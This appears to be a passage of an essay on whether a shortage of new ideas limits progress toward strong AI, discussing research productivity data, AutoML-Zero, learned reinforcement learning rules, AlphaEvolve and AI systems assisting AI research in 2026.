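Later evidence counts against their prediction about dialogue. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute typed conversations. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, the interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The conversations were short, and a machine can pass for human without being able to do a human's job, but the network did handle conversations that were new to it.

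The weather is also a complex system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind reported that a learned network called GraphCast made more accurate forecasts than the leading physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures, up to ten days ahead. The network was trained on about four decades of past weather. Because of chaos, its forecasts still got worse with each extra day, but it outperformed the equations that experts had written without being a perfect model of the weather.

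Weather does follow the same physics every year, while people invent new words, laws and technologies. A network whose parameters stay fixed after training will gradually fall behind unless it can look things up or keep learning. People have the same problem and handle it by learning throughout their lives. Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that a machine needs to do this too, but they have not shown that nobody can build such a machine.

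## Whether new ideas run out, and whether machines can supply them

The claimed proofs fail, but a more modest worry remains. Someone can accept that trained networks have made a lot of progress and still think that strong AI needs a few more ideas as big as the transformer, and that such ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress might then nearly stop before anyone builds strong AI. This version of the ingenuity claim doesn't depend on a proof, and economists have collected a fair amount of evidence on a closely related claim.

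### How fast research effort has to grow

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split technological progress into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it counts equipment as well as people. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry kept up that pace for decades, but it eventually needed more than 18 times as many researchers to do so as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore added only about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

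Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity everywhere they looked. For the United States as a whole, according to a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes from an earlier draft, research productivity halves every 13 years. Suppose that 100 researchers improve some technology by 2% a year, so each contributes 0.02 percentage points. At that rate of decline, holding progress at 2% takes:

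| Years from now | Contribution per researcher (percentage points) | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 13 | 0.01 | 200 |
| 26 | 0.005 | 400 |
| 52 | 0.00125 | 1,600 |
| 100 | about 0.0001 | about 20,700 |

Research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year. The world's population grows by about 1% a year, so a field can keep this up only by drawing people and money from other work, which it can't do forever.

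Progress can continue even when each advance takes more research than the last. An eighteenfold increase over about 21 doublings means that each doubling of chip density took roughly 15% more research than the one before. If the team of the early 1970s had never grown, and had needed two years for the first doubling, it would have needed 2.3 for the second and about 31 for the twenty-first. It would still have completed all 21 doublings, but in about 230 years instead of 42.

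Strong AI also needs only a finite number of ideas, whereas Bloom and colleagues asked what it takes to keep improving at a constant rate forever. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how hard they are to find. Chip designers always knew that the next improvement was to make transistors smaller, but there may be no such path to a missing idea about intelligence. The chip figures therefore make it quite plausible that the ideas will come too slowly, but they give hardly any support to the claim that they will never come.

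Some people doubt that new ideas have become scarce. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that new ideas may face growing barriers to becoming products, or that scientific institutions waste the extra money. This objection is stronger against the figure for the whole economy than against the one for chips, where progress can be measured by counting transistors. But Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews evidence from other fields and finds that innovation has become harder in most of them.

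AI itself has not stalled. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or doubled about every nine months. But the number of people working on AI also grew enormously in those years, so fast progress doesn't show that each of them was finding as much as before.

### The burden of knowledge

One reason for falling productivity may be how much a newcomer has to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators has to absorb more of it before adding anything new. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly. In a later version of the paper, Jones explains that both responses reduce what one person can do alone and force researchers to rely more on teams.

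If a researcher works from 25 to 65, five extra years of training take up an eighth of her career. Narrow expertise may be a bigger problem, because some ideas depend on facts from two fields that no single person knows well. Convolution, for example, came partly from people who knew what Hubel and Wiesel had found in the brains of cats.

Jones drew six predictions from his model and found evidence consistent with each in data on individual inventors. Doctorates also take longer than they used to, and academics collaborate more. These trends fit the model, though email and cheaper travel would also increase collaboration.

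The burden seems light in AI so far. In about 2015, Nielsen thought one person could still master most of the deep ideas in deep learning, and the core of a language model now fits in Karpathy's 200 lines of code. New ideas can also make old expertise unnecessary. For example, a student who took up computer vision after 2012 hardly needed to know why HOG used cells of 8 by 8 pixels.

Machines may also escape the part of the burden that people can't, which is having to start learning from nothing. A company can train one network on most of physics and biology and then copy its parameters as often as it likes, though it's unclear whether a machine can do anything original with that knowledge.

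### Evolving a learning program from nothing

For years, researchers had used automated search to design parts of networks, but they usually gave the search finished layers to arrange, so it could hardly find anything unlike what people had already thought of. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to use search to build the whole learning algorithm from basic arithmetic.

Their search works on short programs with three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer for one example, and Learn changes the memory after the right answer arrives. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying numbers or taking a sine. Real and colleagues left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. The search runs as follows:

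1. Start with a population of between 100 and 1,000 empty programs.
2. Score each program. Run Setup, then go through the training examples, alternating Predict and Learn. Then run Predict alone on new examples and measure its accuracy.
3. Pick ten programs at random and copy the best of them.
4. In nine cases out of ten, change the copy at random. Add or remove an instruction, replace one of the three parts with random instructions, or change what an instruction reads, writes or uses as a constant.
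5. Add the copy to the population, delete the oldest program, and repeat from step 2.

The main task was to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs. Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. Even at the lower speed, 10,000 processes running for five days would test about 9 trillion programs.

Random search rarely found a good program. Even for fitting a simple linear formula, only about one program in 10 million did as well as the standard method, and for some other easy tasks the figure was one in 10^12. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. It could build on intermediate discoveries because, at least in this small setting, partly right designs each raised the score a little.

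In the most striking experiment, small "teacher" networks with random weights supplied the right answers. When there was only one teacher, the search copied that network's weights into its program. With 100 different teachers, copying no longer worked, and the search produced code that trains a two-layer network by gradient descent, the method most researchers had lacked for 17 years after *Perceptrons*. But Real and colleagues had made the search much easier with hints that nobody could have given in 1969. They allowed only operations that such a network needs and fixed the length of each part of the program to match the known solution.

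They dropped these restrictions for the photographs. The best evolved program got 84.1% right, compared with 82.2% for a human-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. The evolved program added noise to the pictures, scaled each correction to a standard size, and summed its weights during training. People already knew versions of all these tricks. Still, the search seemed to adapt to the problem. It added noise inside the network, somewhat as dropout does, in 8 of 30 runs with only 80 training examples, but never with 800.

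People had fixed a lot in advance:

- the division into three parts and the order in which they ran
- the list of operations and the layout of the memory
- the rule that a program handles one example at a time, which excluded methods that compare many examples
- the lack of loops, which meant that the search had to discover every extra layer separately
- the pictures, the labels and the score

This language could not express convolution, so the search could never have found a method people were already using in the 1980s. Somebody also had to read the evolved programs line by line to work out which constants to tune for new tasks. The experiment shows that a machine can find learning methods within a space that people designed with learning methods in mind.

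### A learning rule found by a machine

Five years later, a machine found a reinforcement learning rule that was competitive with the best ones people had designed. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by acting and receiving rewards, as Samuel's checkers program did in a simple way. Experts had written such rules by hand, after much trial and error. An earlier attempt, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had found a rule using only toy environments, and that rule achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari video games.

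Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, published a much stronger version in *Nature*. They replaced the hand-written rule with a network, which they call the meta-network. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards, and determines how the agent should change. Its parameters start out random, so at first the rule is useless. Then:

1. Many agents play different games, and all of them learn by the current rule.
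2. The program estimates how a small change to each parameter of the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance.
3. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that helps.
4. After many repetitions, the experimenters fix the rule and use it to train new agents on new games.

This applies the learning reply one level up, since training now supplies part of the training method. Oh and colleagues found one learning rule using 57 Atari games and another using 103 environments, some of them harder. By their account, the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. The rules also worked in games not used to discover them, such as the dungeon game NetHack, and improved when the experimenters supplied more varied environments.

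The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody defined. Oh and colleagues found that these contain information about upcoming large rewards and about how varied the agent's own later choices would be. So the search had found something useful that people had not specified.

But people still designed the agents' networks, chose the games, and wrote the procedure that trains the meta-network. Adding another level on top can reduce how much people have to get right, but somebody still has to write the outermost procedure.

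### AlphaEvolve

AutoML-Zero changed its programs blindly, but *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose the changes, so each change can draw on what people have already written about programming and mathematics. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve picks a promising program, shows it to a language model with some earlier attempts, and asks for an edit. It runs and scores the new version, stores it, and starts again. Thousands of proposals are enough, while an earlier DeepMind system needed millions.

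The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve's takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 were already known, but they can't be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. For matrices with about a million rows, AlphaEvolve's method is applied ten times over, and (48/49)^10 is about 0.81, so it uses about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

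AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by improving a program that searches for such methods. Novikov and colleagues gave it an ordinary gradient-based program to start from, and it made 15 successive changes. They also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, beating the previous record of 592.

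Some of the gains fed back into AI. According to the company's own figures in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system:

- recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling
- made one important calculation in the Gemini language models 23% faster
- cut Gemini's training time by 1% as a result

Gemini models proposed the changes, so AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the model it depends on. But the effect is small. If each new generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, ten generations would together cut it by less than 10%.

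AlphaEvolve can work only where a program can score the answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides this scoring function, and that writing a good one can be hard. Google DeepMind reported setting up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts working with the system over many months to find the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. The difference is probably that success is exactly defined when the goal is to beat a mathematical record, while many scientific goals become clear only as people see what goes wrong.

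A search for the missing ideas behind strong AI would have the same difficulty. A program can easily measure the loss of a small network, but Gundlach and colleagues warned that some ideas look ordinary until somebody tries them at great scale. Training a frontier model to score each of a thousand proposals would cost far too much. People would have to find a cheaper test that predicts how a proposal performs at that scale, and finding one may itself take a good idea.

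### AI systems doing AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were giving their models much broader research work, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The rise is too large to dismiss, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic uses "led" as a scientist would.

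The same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI defines this as a system that handles clearly specified research jobs while people direct it, including some that would take a good researcher several days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

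OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 workdays for its agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. eWeek describes people choosing the work while several agents each handle a limited piece of it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, evidently takes the acceleration seriously. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he called for a voluntary slowdown because of the dangers. If companies do slow down for that reason, the slowdown won't be evidence of whether they had the ingenuity to continue.

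Independent tests are rarer, and their results are less favorable. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the outcome fits the companies' descriptions, in which machines carry out research tasks and people decide which tasks are worth doing.

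How much this speeds up research depends on the parts that remain slow. If machines do a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for programs that run partly in parallel, also limits how much machines can speed up a project when they speed up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and machines make it ten times faster. The whole project then goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this happening at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

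By Bloom and colleagues' formula, a one-off doubling of research speed would make up for 13 years of falling research productivity at the average American rate. That would be very useful, but productivity would keep falling, and machines would have to keep getting better at research to offset this for good.

If machines did supply new ideas, each generation of AI could help build the next, and progress could sustain itself. Suppose each new generation would take 15% more research than the last, but the previous generation cuts the human work by 20%. Each generation then takes people only 0.92 times as much work as the one before (1.15 × 0.8). If the machines cut the work by just 10%, the figure is about 1.04, so the human work grows with each generation. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that these feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for progress to sustain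 itself.

Anthropic has described several possible futures. According to The Decoder, the company thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, and it thinks it is on a path where machines do more and more of the work while people keep control of the direction. The company has an interest in that forecast. But people can reach strong AI without a self-sustaining loop if machines help them enough to find whatever is still missing, even if each step takes longer than the last.

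### Whether the reply is circular

Machines can help supply the missing ideas only after people have built machines capable of helping. The reply that machines will supply them therefore fails if people aren't clever enough to build such machines. The last step of the 2014 LessWrong argument is much the same objection, that people need the understanding first.

The objection is not decisive, because machines much weaker than strong AI can also help to build it. People can build a limited tool, use it to build a better one, and continue, as toolmakers have done since they first used stone tools to shape other tools. They only need to be able to make each tool with the help of the previous one. This process can still fail if some step is too large, so it matters how far people have already come.

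Since the 1980s, gradient descent has found parameters that nobody could write by hand. Machines have also found better algorithms and at least one competitive learning rule, as long as people supplied a way to score the results. By 2026 they could do much of the programming for AI research and, by the companies' own accounts, complete well-defined tasks that take a researcher days. People built these systems without first understanding how intelligence works, so the 2014 argument was wrong about what it takes to make a computer useful in research.

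This help with labour can also ease a shortage of ideas, though a defender of the ingenuity claim can answer that the two are different problems. Dalal and Triggs arrived at many of the choices in HOG by trying alternatives and measuring the results, and the teams that filter training data today work the same way. When ideas come from trials, help with running the trials produces more ideas, at least until there isn't enough computing power for more experiments.

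It would help less if the missing idea is a new way of seeing the problem, because no existing score would reward that. To find one, a machine would have to choose its own question and recognise a good answer without a human-written test. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied started from questions that people had already chosen, and even then the people who knew those questions best rejected the answers.
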